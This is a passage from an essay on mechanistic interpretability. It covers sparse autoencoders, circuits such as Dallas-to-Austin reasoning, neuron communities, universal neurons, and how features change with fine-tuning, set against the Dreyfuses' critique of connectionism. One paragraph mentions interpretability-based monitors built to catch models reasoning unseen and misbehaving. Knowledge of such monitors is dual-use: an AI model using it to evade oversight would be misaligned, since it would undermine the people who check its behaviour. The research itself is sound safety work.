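I find this impressive but hard to interpret. A verbaliser is a complete language model, and it may extract information from the activity that the original network never uses. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues chose a simple autoencoder partly because stronger methods might recover features that the network itself can't access. The autoencoder computes each feature with a weighted sum and a ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as one layer of the network. A verbaliser is far more powerful than the next layer, so its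 success shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether the network can access it.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, offers a way to avoid false descriptions. Feng's model writes passages that should strongly activate a direction, instead of describing it. Anyone can test this by running the passages through the original network. They activated 89 per cent of the latents that Feng had kept out of training. The reader still has to work out what the passages have in common.

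### How much has been recovered?

One group of features, those for the boroughs of London, can be checked against something like a complete list. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest autoencoder. Since the model could name the others too, it must represent them somehow. Finding features this rare would probably require far more latents.

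Researchers have recovered a large but incomplete collection of directions. Many are specific when strongly active and have the effects expected from their labels. Nobody has recovered the full set for any large language model, or shown that there is one correct way to divide its activity into features. Weak activations remain unreliable, and a latent's inactivity is poor evidence that its feature is absent. Natural language autoencoders have broader coverage, but they do not fill these gaps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that they replace the learned dictionary with English. They produce a reading of the whole pattern, without a separate direction for each statement in the reading. Hubert Dreyfus accepted readings of that kind in 2002.

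In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to problems where it could measure success. One of his reasons was a case at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim at a full understanding of networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives priority to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months.

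Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and researchers need to find out why models have misbehaved. He also reports that fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard. The change of priorities shows that the people who had put the most work into full decomposition no longer expect it soon, though it doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible.

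Researchers still use directions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that applies one fixed linear map to each layer and reads off the concepts a model is using at intermediate steps. A few researchers now think the field gave up on single units too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed units of InceptionV1 and that most units in modern networks are understandable without further decomposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each unit adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

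## Can behaviour be traced through single units?

Researchers have traced several behaviours of language models to small groups of hidden units, and in one case changing a single unit changed most of the answers. This evidence concerns what a unit does rather than what it stands for. A unit may have an accurate label but no effect on the output, or it may be essential to an answer although nobody has found a good description of the inputs that activate it.

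### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small set of units or latents, with their connections, that accounts for a given behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the network once with only the circuit working and once with only the circuit disabled. They disable a unit by fixing its activation at its average over many inputs.

Let m measure the behaviour, for example how strongly the network prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. The two standard scores for a circuit C are then

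faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness(C) = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m(M) is the result for the intact network, m(C) the result with only the circuit working, m(M without C) the result with only the circuit disabled, and m(∅) the result with everything disabled. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The second name is confusing, because a *low* score means that the circuit is complete and nothing outside it can produce the behaviour.

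Suppose the intact network scores 6 and the fully disabled one scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 5, its faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. If the network scores 2 without the circuit, the completeness is 1/5, or 0.2.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If two groups of units can each produce the whole behaviour, either group alone has a faithfulness of 1. But disabling that group leaves the behaviour unchanged, so its completeness is also 1, which is a bad score. Neither score depends on whether anyone can say what the units stand for.

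### From Dallas to Austin

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person might first think of Texas and then of Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, does something similar without writing down the intermediate step.

They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents active on one prompt, with arrows showing which latents contribute to others and to the answer. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the transcoders described earlier. In the graph, latents for Dallas lead to latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" lead to latents that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to "Austin".

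A graph like this is a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by replacing the Texas latents with latents for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the replacement should have made no difference.

The result holds for more than one question and model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests 100 such questions, half with a US state as the missing step and half with a country. An automatic procedure for labelling and grouping latents found a group for the missing step in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. In *MicroLens* (2026), a linear "lens" applied to Google's Gemma-3-4B-it detects "Texas" at the word "Dallas" in an early layer. "Texas" appears at the last word of the prompt at layer 23,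 three layers before "Austin" does.

But the Dreyfuses wrote about a network's own units, and a transcoder is a second network that only approximates the original. Someone could accept every step of the Dallas graph and still hold that the original network's units are unreadable.

### Subject and verb

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits made of the units themselves. Their first test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They paired each sentence with one in which the subject's number was changed, such as "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

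Earlier work had suggested that such circuits need far more units than latents. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes.

The first was to measure the units at a different point. In each layer of this type, Llama uses a nonlinear function to compute 14,336 activations. An output projection then mixes these into 4,096 weighted sums, which the layer adds to the model's main channel. Earlier comparisons had used the sums. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the nonlinear function gives the axes of single units the special status discussed earlier, which the sums do not have.

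The second change was a better way to estimate each unit's contribution. Disabling all 458,752 units one at a time would be slow. A quicker method is to multiply the difference in a unit's activation between the two sentences by the rate at which m changes with that activation:

attribution = Δv · ∂m/∂v

This works perfectly if the rest of the network is linear, but it isn't. For example, Llama uses the function x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid from Hinton's network. When x is 2, the output is 1.76, but the slope is 1.09, so multiplying the slope by x gives 2.18, which is too much credit.

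Integrated gradients, the method in most earlier work, corrects this by averaging the slope over many small steps. In the example it approaches 1.76 as the steps get smaller, but it can be noisy in deep networks, and here it required ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds σ(x) fixed at its value for the current input. With σ(2) fixed at 0.88, multiplying the slope by x gives 1.76 after a single backward pass. RelP simplifies other nonlinear steps in a similar way, and where the network multiplies two quantities, it halves the slope to avoid counting their product twice. Arora and colleagues used these simplifications only to choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits in the original network.

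Roughly 100 to 200 units were enough to account for the choice of verb, and at about 200, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect. Circuits made of autoencoder latents needed about as many. Results were similar in two Gemma-2 models, though there the units came close to the latents but did not clearly match them.

Two hundred units are fewer than one in 2,000. But the circuit is only part of the mechanism, because the model's attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, still work normally in these tests. There are also far more connections between units than units. When Arora and colleagues removed connections instead of units, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80 per cent.

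### Texas in single units

They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model, using 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 units, after they excluded 12 that are active on almost every input. They labelled the units with the automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which cover positive and negative activations separately. They chose 23 units with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which match the groups in the Claude graph.

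| Group | Units | Examples of what the units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Some of these labels fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" units responds mainly to Houston, and nobody would guess from the description "words ending in *un*" alone that the unit helps to produce "Austin".

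Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", they found a value that changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggested. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Choosing the multiplier separately for each group makes it easier to find some effect, but it doesn't explain why the effects matched the names.

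Arora and colleagues examined a single unit in layer 23, labelled as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals. Reducing or increasing its activation alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the 50 questions. The model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin", as if it had stopped one step early. Huang and colleagues, who found no such unit in GPT-2 XL, had chosen units by the quality of their descriptions. Arora and colleagues chose this one by its estimated effect, which is a more direct way to find units that affect behaviour.

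Choosing units by their effect also turns up some with misleading labels. Arora and colleagues traced how the model answered 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. One unit's automatic description mentions the word "and" before lists. But when a random problem whose answer ends in 1 is compared with a random problem whose answer doesn't, the unit's attribution is higher for the first 99.9 per cent of the time. Searching so many units will turn up some matches by chance, so they also looked for units that track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no obvious use in decimal addition. No unit tracked these remainders much better than guessing.

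Grouping units by hand is slow, and *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, automates it. For the Dallas question, steering the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with 93 per cent probability. Steering the group labelled "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5 per cent. Many other groups had sensible labels about other states but hardly affected the answer.

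### Groups that recur across texts

In all these experiments, researchers chose a behaviour first and then looked for its units. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started with the units instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages and recorded the five units in each layer that most influenced the model's prediction of the next word. A clustering program then grouped units that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies. This produced thousands of groups, which the researchers call communities.

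They tested the communities on ten million new passages, using KL divergence to measure how much an intervention changes the model's probabilities for the next word. It is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a word and the intervention halves that word's probability, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. A community counted as explaining its share of a prediction if it passed three tests in the same set of layers:

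1. Removing the community changes the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7).
2. Removing the other units in those layers changes it little (at most 0.2).
3. Removing the units in those layers, community included, changes it a lot (at least 0.7).

The third test is necessary because any group of units would pass the second if the layers made no difference to the prediction. In the second and third tests, the researchers did not alter a few units that are influential on a large share of texts.

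One community of six units, spread across six layers, helps the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing these six units gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all of the 86,016 units in those layers except these six and four of the generally influential units gave a median of 0.053.

Removing any one of the six, however, had almost no effect. In a closer test on 100 passages, with the other units in those layers already removed, the average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever unit was missing. The strongest unit produced most of the effect when it was the only one left, but the other five could replace it. Ablating these units one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them mattered. Not every community has spare units like this. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a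 single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities of up to 128 units passed the three tests in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of the new passages. For 3.3 per cent, a single community passed in at least twelve layers at once. In a smaller comparison, shuffling units between communities reduced the share of passages with a passing community from 9.9 to 2.9 per cent, so chance accounts for some of the successes but not most.

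These explanations are partial, since all the other layers keep working normally. They also cover rather narrow behaviours. When a language model sorted the communities by function, 42 per cent completed common phrases such as "each other", and about 20 per cent mainly suppressed or promoted a particular word. Fewer than 4 per cent retrieved facts or calculated something. Shilov and colleagues note that the remaining passages may involve small groups that their method missed. The method examined only the last position in each passage, and at each setting it could assign a unit to only one community.

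### How many units does each word need?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the selected expert blocks to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The remaining units differ from token to token, so this doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2 per cent of its units.

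They also grouped the situations in which a unit is strongly active by which other units drive it and which ones use its output. Most units had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Liu, Miao and colleagues had found several meanings per unit in other models, but they sorted the texts that activate a unit, and a unit can have the same role in unrelated texts.

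Tigges and colleagues then tested written descriptions of the units. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the unit from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a description as vague as "chemistry" would rule out most random passages. In a harder test, they removed the unit and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the units contribute when strongly active, but it doesn't cover weaker activations.

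The low share of units each token needs is less impressive than it seems, because it leaves out a shared block that every token passes through. As inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, Tigges and colleagues left that block intact, so they had kept about 18 per cent of the active units in total. When all the units are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough for the same rise in loss.

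inneratom-ai also tested 23 models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed per token falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the *number* needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read a circuit of 286,000 units, even if each one has a good label.

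The choice of text may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Qwen study, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people originally wanted to look inside language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Units that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe in those situations.

### Networks with few connections

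Another approach is to train a network whose circuits are simple from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried limiting the number of active units, without success. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues limited the connections instead. They trained language models in which only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had just a few connections. Then, for each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that was not needed for that task.

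The remaining circuits were simpler than those in ordinary models, and often contained units that correspond to natural concepts, joined by a few connections that people could follow. The team's forum post, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes many of the circuits as simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. It adds that weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so the method will probably never produce a leading commercial model directly.

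A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match what the whole model computes. This can happen because the pruning looks for any small set of parts that performs the task, and that set may reach the right answers in a different way from the whole model. The faithfulness formula can't rule this out because it compares only the outputs.

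### Few units for a task, many without a label

The circuit results count most clearly against the idea that mixed, graded units are the wrong place to look for an explanation of behaviour. Arora and colleagues found recognisable steps of reasoning in single units of an ordinary model not trained to be readable, and changing those units changed the model's answer in ways that made sense.

They are much weaker evidence against the claim that *most* units cannot be interpreted. The agreement circuits leave out more than 99.9 per cent of the model's units, so they provide no evidence about whether those units can be interpreted. Of the 257 units for the Dallas question, the researchers put only 23 in their final diagram. Some of the other 234 may well be interpretable, but a circuit can be small and faithful even if most of its units are unlabelled. Only the Qwen study addresses most units directly,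 and only for one model.

A unit that has a clear role in one circuit may have a different one elsewhere. Shone and Dunlap describe a unit in the chat version of Llama that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit looks polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but its output has a single effect, which its automatic description omits. That effect is only to supply a name, though, and the two facts have nothing else in common.

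## Do the features survive retraining?

Even a well-tested interpretation of a unit describes only one trained network. If a different random start would have produced other features, or a little more training would change them, the interpretation may reflect that network's history more than its domain. The Dreyfus brothers suggested both possibilities, citing unspecified calculations for random starts and a thought experiment for further learning. Within two years, three philosophers had trained a pair of networks that bears on both claims.

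### Sixteen statements and seventeen

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network, Network A, to classify statements such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. Eight input units coded the animal and eight coded the property. These fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. They trained the network on sixteen statements, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It then correctly classified two new statements, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

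Network B learned the same sixteen statements as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in "many and widespread" ways, and Ramsey and colleagues could not identify any part of Network B that held the extra statement. They concluded that the countless networks that store the fact that dogs have fur have "no projectable features in common" that a network theorist could describe. A projectable feature is one that can appear in scientific laws.

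They questioned the everyday notion of belief. We ordinarily assume that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that a particular belief can cause an action on one occasion and have no effect on another. They argued that if human memory works like these networks, nothing in it fits that description, and beliefs may not exist.

However, different weights are weak evidence of different features. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the table of weights but not the network's answers, and there are 24 ways to order four units. If the units are sigmoids, reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it also leaves the answers unchanged, provided the output unit's bias is adjusted to compensate. Each of the four units can be reversed or not, so 24 × 2⁴, or 384, different sets of weights give exactly the same answers. Ramsey and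 colleagues also do not describe a second network trained on the original sixteen statements, and two such networks might have differed as much as A and B did.

Their input code makes it possible to add the seventeenth statement to Network A without changing the original sixteen answers. "Eggs" turns on two input units that are off in all the other statements, so the weights from those two units don't affect the other answers. If someone adjusted the four weights from one of these units until "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden activations as "Fish have fins", the network would accept the new statement. Restoring the four weights would erase only that statement. This method depends on having unused inputs, and back-propagation would probably spread the change more widely.

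Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code of this general kind would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to critics to find one. Several people, including Gary Cottrell, suggested looking at the pattern of activation over the four hidden units, which differs for each statement. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it. Others suggested that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a network's dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

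These are reasonable replies about beliefs, but they don't support the Dreyfuses' objection. A feature such as a person's generation is a property of the current input, so the right place to look for it is in the activations that input produces.

Other critics denied that the networks cast doubt on the existence of beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not support our ordinary view of medium-sized objects, but that this does not imply there are no tables. Bogdan (2015) argues that everyday psychology is a practice of sharing information about one another and does not assume any particular design of the mind. Neither reply affects the comparison of the two networks.

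### Units that match across random starts

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of random starting weights on a much larger scale in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every unit in one copy with those of every unit in the other four.

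Among tens of thousands of candidates, the best match for any unit will look fairly good, so Gurnee and colleagues also correlated each unit with random mixtures of the units in each layer and subtracted the best of those correlations. If a unit's best correlations average 0.8 with single units and 0.2 with mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

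In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 units passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another language model, and was 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. The cutoff is arbitrary, but a unit that had a close match in one other copy usually had one in all of them.

Universal units usually had clear interpretations. Many responded to a single word or part of a word. Others responded to a comma in the previous position, to a token's position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal unit responded most strongly to the letter by itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

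A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), looked at several points during training. The share of universal units rose from under 5 per cent after 100,000 steps to nearly 6 per cent after 300,000, and most units that were universal early on remained so. The paper also reports that ablating these units changed the models' predictions considerably, while ablating all the others, about 94 per cent of the total, changed them very little. That result is surprising and needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

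About 95 to 99 per cent of the units in these models had no close counterpart in a model that differed only in its random start. This supports the Dreyfuses' objection, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single units are the wrong level for analysing most of a network's behaviour. But some broader patterns did recur. In all five copies, units that promote a particular set of words became more common from about halfway through the layers, and units that suppress such a set outnumbered them near the end.

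### Units and whole spaces

Two networks can have the same features even if none of their units match, as the three NETtalk networks suggested. Where Laakso and Cottrell compared distances between activation patterns, a measure that is now common, centred kernel alignment or CKA, uses the covariances between units. In its simplest form it is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ cov(xᵢ, yⱼ)² / √[Σᵢⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)² · Σᵢⱼ cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)²]

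where xᵢ is the activation of unit i in one network, yⱼ is the activation of unit j in the other, and both networks receive the same inputs. The result is 0 if no unit in one network covaries with any unit in the other, and 1 if the two spaces are the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

In the earlier example, one network has pure units for a and b, and the other has the sum and difference units. If a and b are independent and each has a variance of 1, each of the four covariances between the networks is 1 or −1, so the top of the fraction is 4. The two sums under the root are 2 and 8, so the bottom is also 4 and CKA is 1. But the correlation between any unit in one network and any unit in the other is only 0.71 in size. If each unit in the second network mixed 100 such features in equal amounts, the correlation would fall to 0.1, and CKA could still be 1.

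Two networks can also have a high CKA despite real differences, because features with a large variance dominate the score. If the networks share a unit with a variance of 100, and each has a second unit with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other network, their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, even though half the units in each network have no match in the other.

Researchers have reached mixed conclusions about whether whole representation spaces survive retraining. Gurnee and colleagues cite one study that found very low similarity between networks trained from different initializations, and another that found the same low-dimensional subspaces but with different axes. Model stitching tests similarity by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple linear map. If the joined network still performs well, the two originals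 probably represent things in similar ways, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that networks can often be joined this way with little loss in performance.

### One network, different latents

If the features are directions across many units, sparse autoencoders should be able to show whether two networks share them, but only if the method finds the same features each time it is run on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't.

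They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity between partners. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They did the pairing once for the weights that read the layer and once for the weights that rebuild it. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

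Only 42 per cent of the 32,768 latents were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, though on average their descriptions scored lower than those of the matched latents. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and an unrelated description.

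Each autoencoder may have room for only some of the network's features, and which ones it finds may depend on its random start. If so, larger autoencoders should agree more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. The explanation could still be right, because the extra latents may be for rarer features that are easier to miss. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty also agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues found a match for 94 per cent of latents between two autoencoders with only 3,072 latents each. That test was less strict, though, because it compared only the directions that rebuild the layer.

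Different runs may also use different axes for the same subspace, as the sum and difference units do for a and b. Shi and colleagues describe evidence for this from Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the layer and predict the next word. The unstable ones had weak effects individually, but together they lay in subspaces that did reappear. If this holds generally, much of the difference between runs is in how they divide up the same information.

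### Is a latent a basic unit?

Even a latent that appeared in every run might not be a basic element of the network's representation. Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find canonical units, their term for a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further.

Researchers tested whether a small autoencoder for GPT-2 had found all the features by adding latents from a larger one. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", and the autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller autoencoder already represented.

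To test whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder's 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into elements for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's elements, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

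The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one must be active. A larger autoencoder can therefore reduce its sparsity penalty by combining features, which differs from the feature splitting described earlier.

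The evidence that Einstein is a compound is incomplete. The elements account for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that the test used the autoencoder's weights without checking activations or intervening. The test doesn't show how GPT-2 itself divides things up, but it does mean we can't treat a list of latents as the elements that Leibniz or the young Wittgenstein hoped for, even if every latent has a good label.

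### After further training

Developers often train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it closely resembles the Dreyfuses' extra lesson. It is how a base model, which only continues text, becomes a chat model that answers questions. The fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, so researchers can compare the two directly.

The simplest comparison applies one autoencoder, trained on the original model, to both the original and the fine-tuned model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) did this for four kinds of fine-tuning, including training on mathematics problems and on the use of software tools. The cosine similarity between a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96, but the similarity between the latents' activations fell as low as 0.557, with larger drops in deeper layers.

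The first number is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the cosine can stay high even when everything that depends on the input has changed. Suppose every activation pattern has a common part of length 5 and an input-dependent part of length 1. If fine-tuning replaces the second part with an unrelated one of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine is still 25/26, or 0.96. The second number can make the change look larger than it is. An autoencoder trained on the old model may encode small shifts in the new one incorrectly, and a latent close to its threshold can switch on or off after a tiny change. The model may also use the latents more or less than before without their meanings changing.

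Some results favour that last possibility. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on mathematics, the 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25 per cent of the total change. Zeroing the most changed latents quickly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, while zeroing random ones did not. However, the study assumes that each latent still stands for the same thing after fine-tuning, which is the point in dispute.

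*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that connects images with text. After fine-tuning, the model's CKA similarity to the original was 0.99, the overlap in active latents was 0.78, and the model gave more weight to latents relevant to its new task. But this fine-tuning method penalised adding or removing latents, so ordinary training would probably produce less overlap.

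### New latents and false alarms

A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, makes it possible to look for features that are new. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each latent has one activation but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activity. The lengths of these directions show how much each model needs the latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the ratio

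R = |d_base| / (|d_base| + |d_tuned|)

where d_base and d_tuned are the latent's directions in the base model and the fine-tuned one. A value near 1 means that only the base model has the latent, a value near 0 that only the fine-tuned model has it, and a value near 0.5 that they share it.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder of the original design produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were not actually specific to it.

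The sparsity penalty causes the false alarms in two ways. It can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero when the feature is present there but weak. The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones, because it adds the lengths of the two directions in either case, so the crosscoder can represent a single feature as one "base-only" latent and one "chat-only" latent.

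Minder and colleagues detected these cases by checking how well a supposedly new latent could explain the base model's activity. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents and doesn't penalise length, which largely removed the problem.

The remaining latents are good candidates for features that chat training added. Several concern refusing requests, and one is active when the user has said something false. Another is active on questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Ordinary text has no such markers, so training could add latents for them without changing the existing ones.

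To see whether these latents matter, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activity, added the contributions of chosen latents, and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. Of the 3,176 latents most specific to the chat model, adding the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few words of a reply, compared with 6 per cent for the bottom half. Over whole replies, though, the part of the activity the crosscoder failed to rebuild mattered at least as much as all its latents together.

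The false alarms included 109 pairs of latents, each with one base-only and one chat-only latent, whose directions were nearly the same. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the direction had survived fine-tuning but the inputs that activated it had changed. The Dreyfuses identified features by the inputs they respond to, and by that definition these features changed. They survived if one identifies a feature by its direction instead.

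Minder and colleagues could not tell a new latent from an old one with a changed pattern of activity, and newer studies have found the opposite error, in which crosscoders count different features as shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that training a standard crosscoder favors shared latents because they help to reconstruct both models' activations at once. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), many latents counted as shared although their directions in the two models were almost at right angles. The paper takes this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. But nothing in separate training makes two models use the same direction for the same feature, so this evidence is weaker than it would be for a model and its fine-tuned copy.

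The amount of change also depends on the new material. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compared a language model with a version that had learned to handle images. On text, the autoencoder's directions stayed close to those for the original model in every layer. On images, they differed in the early layers and were closer in deeper ones. Autoencoders with random starting weights showed almost no alignment with the original. The agreement on text may therefore reflect the autoencoders' starting weights as well as the model's stability.

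### Stable enough to be invariant?

Because of these opposite biases, no single percentage for how many features persist, change or appear is very reliable. The results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning keeps most of what a model represents, changes how much the model uses some of it, and adds a smaller amount. The brothers claimed only that one more association would change *some* features. That is probably true, but it is a much weaker objection than it sounds if most of the others stay the same.

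Surviving fine-tuning is also a poor test of whether a feature belongs to the domain. A fine-tuned model starts with all the original model's features, including any that arose by chance from its initial random weights, and those may survive just as well. A feature that recurs in networks trained from different random weights is better evidence, because those networks share only their design and training. Very few single units in the GPT-2 models recur in this way. Those that do mostly track letters, words, grammar and topics, which are properties of the text the models learned from.

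Subspaces seem to recur more often than single units or latents, but they don't supply what the Dreyfuses meant by "invariant structural features of the domain". One can choose many sets of axes for the same subspace, and a theory built from context-free elements needs a reason to prefer one set. Autoencoders don't yet provide that reason, since the axes they find differ from one run to the next. However, Hubert Dreyfus's test in 1992 was whether networks that learn the same task have any features in common, at any level of abstraction, and the universal units alone show that they do.

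## Do readable features amount to a theory of the domain?

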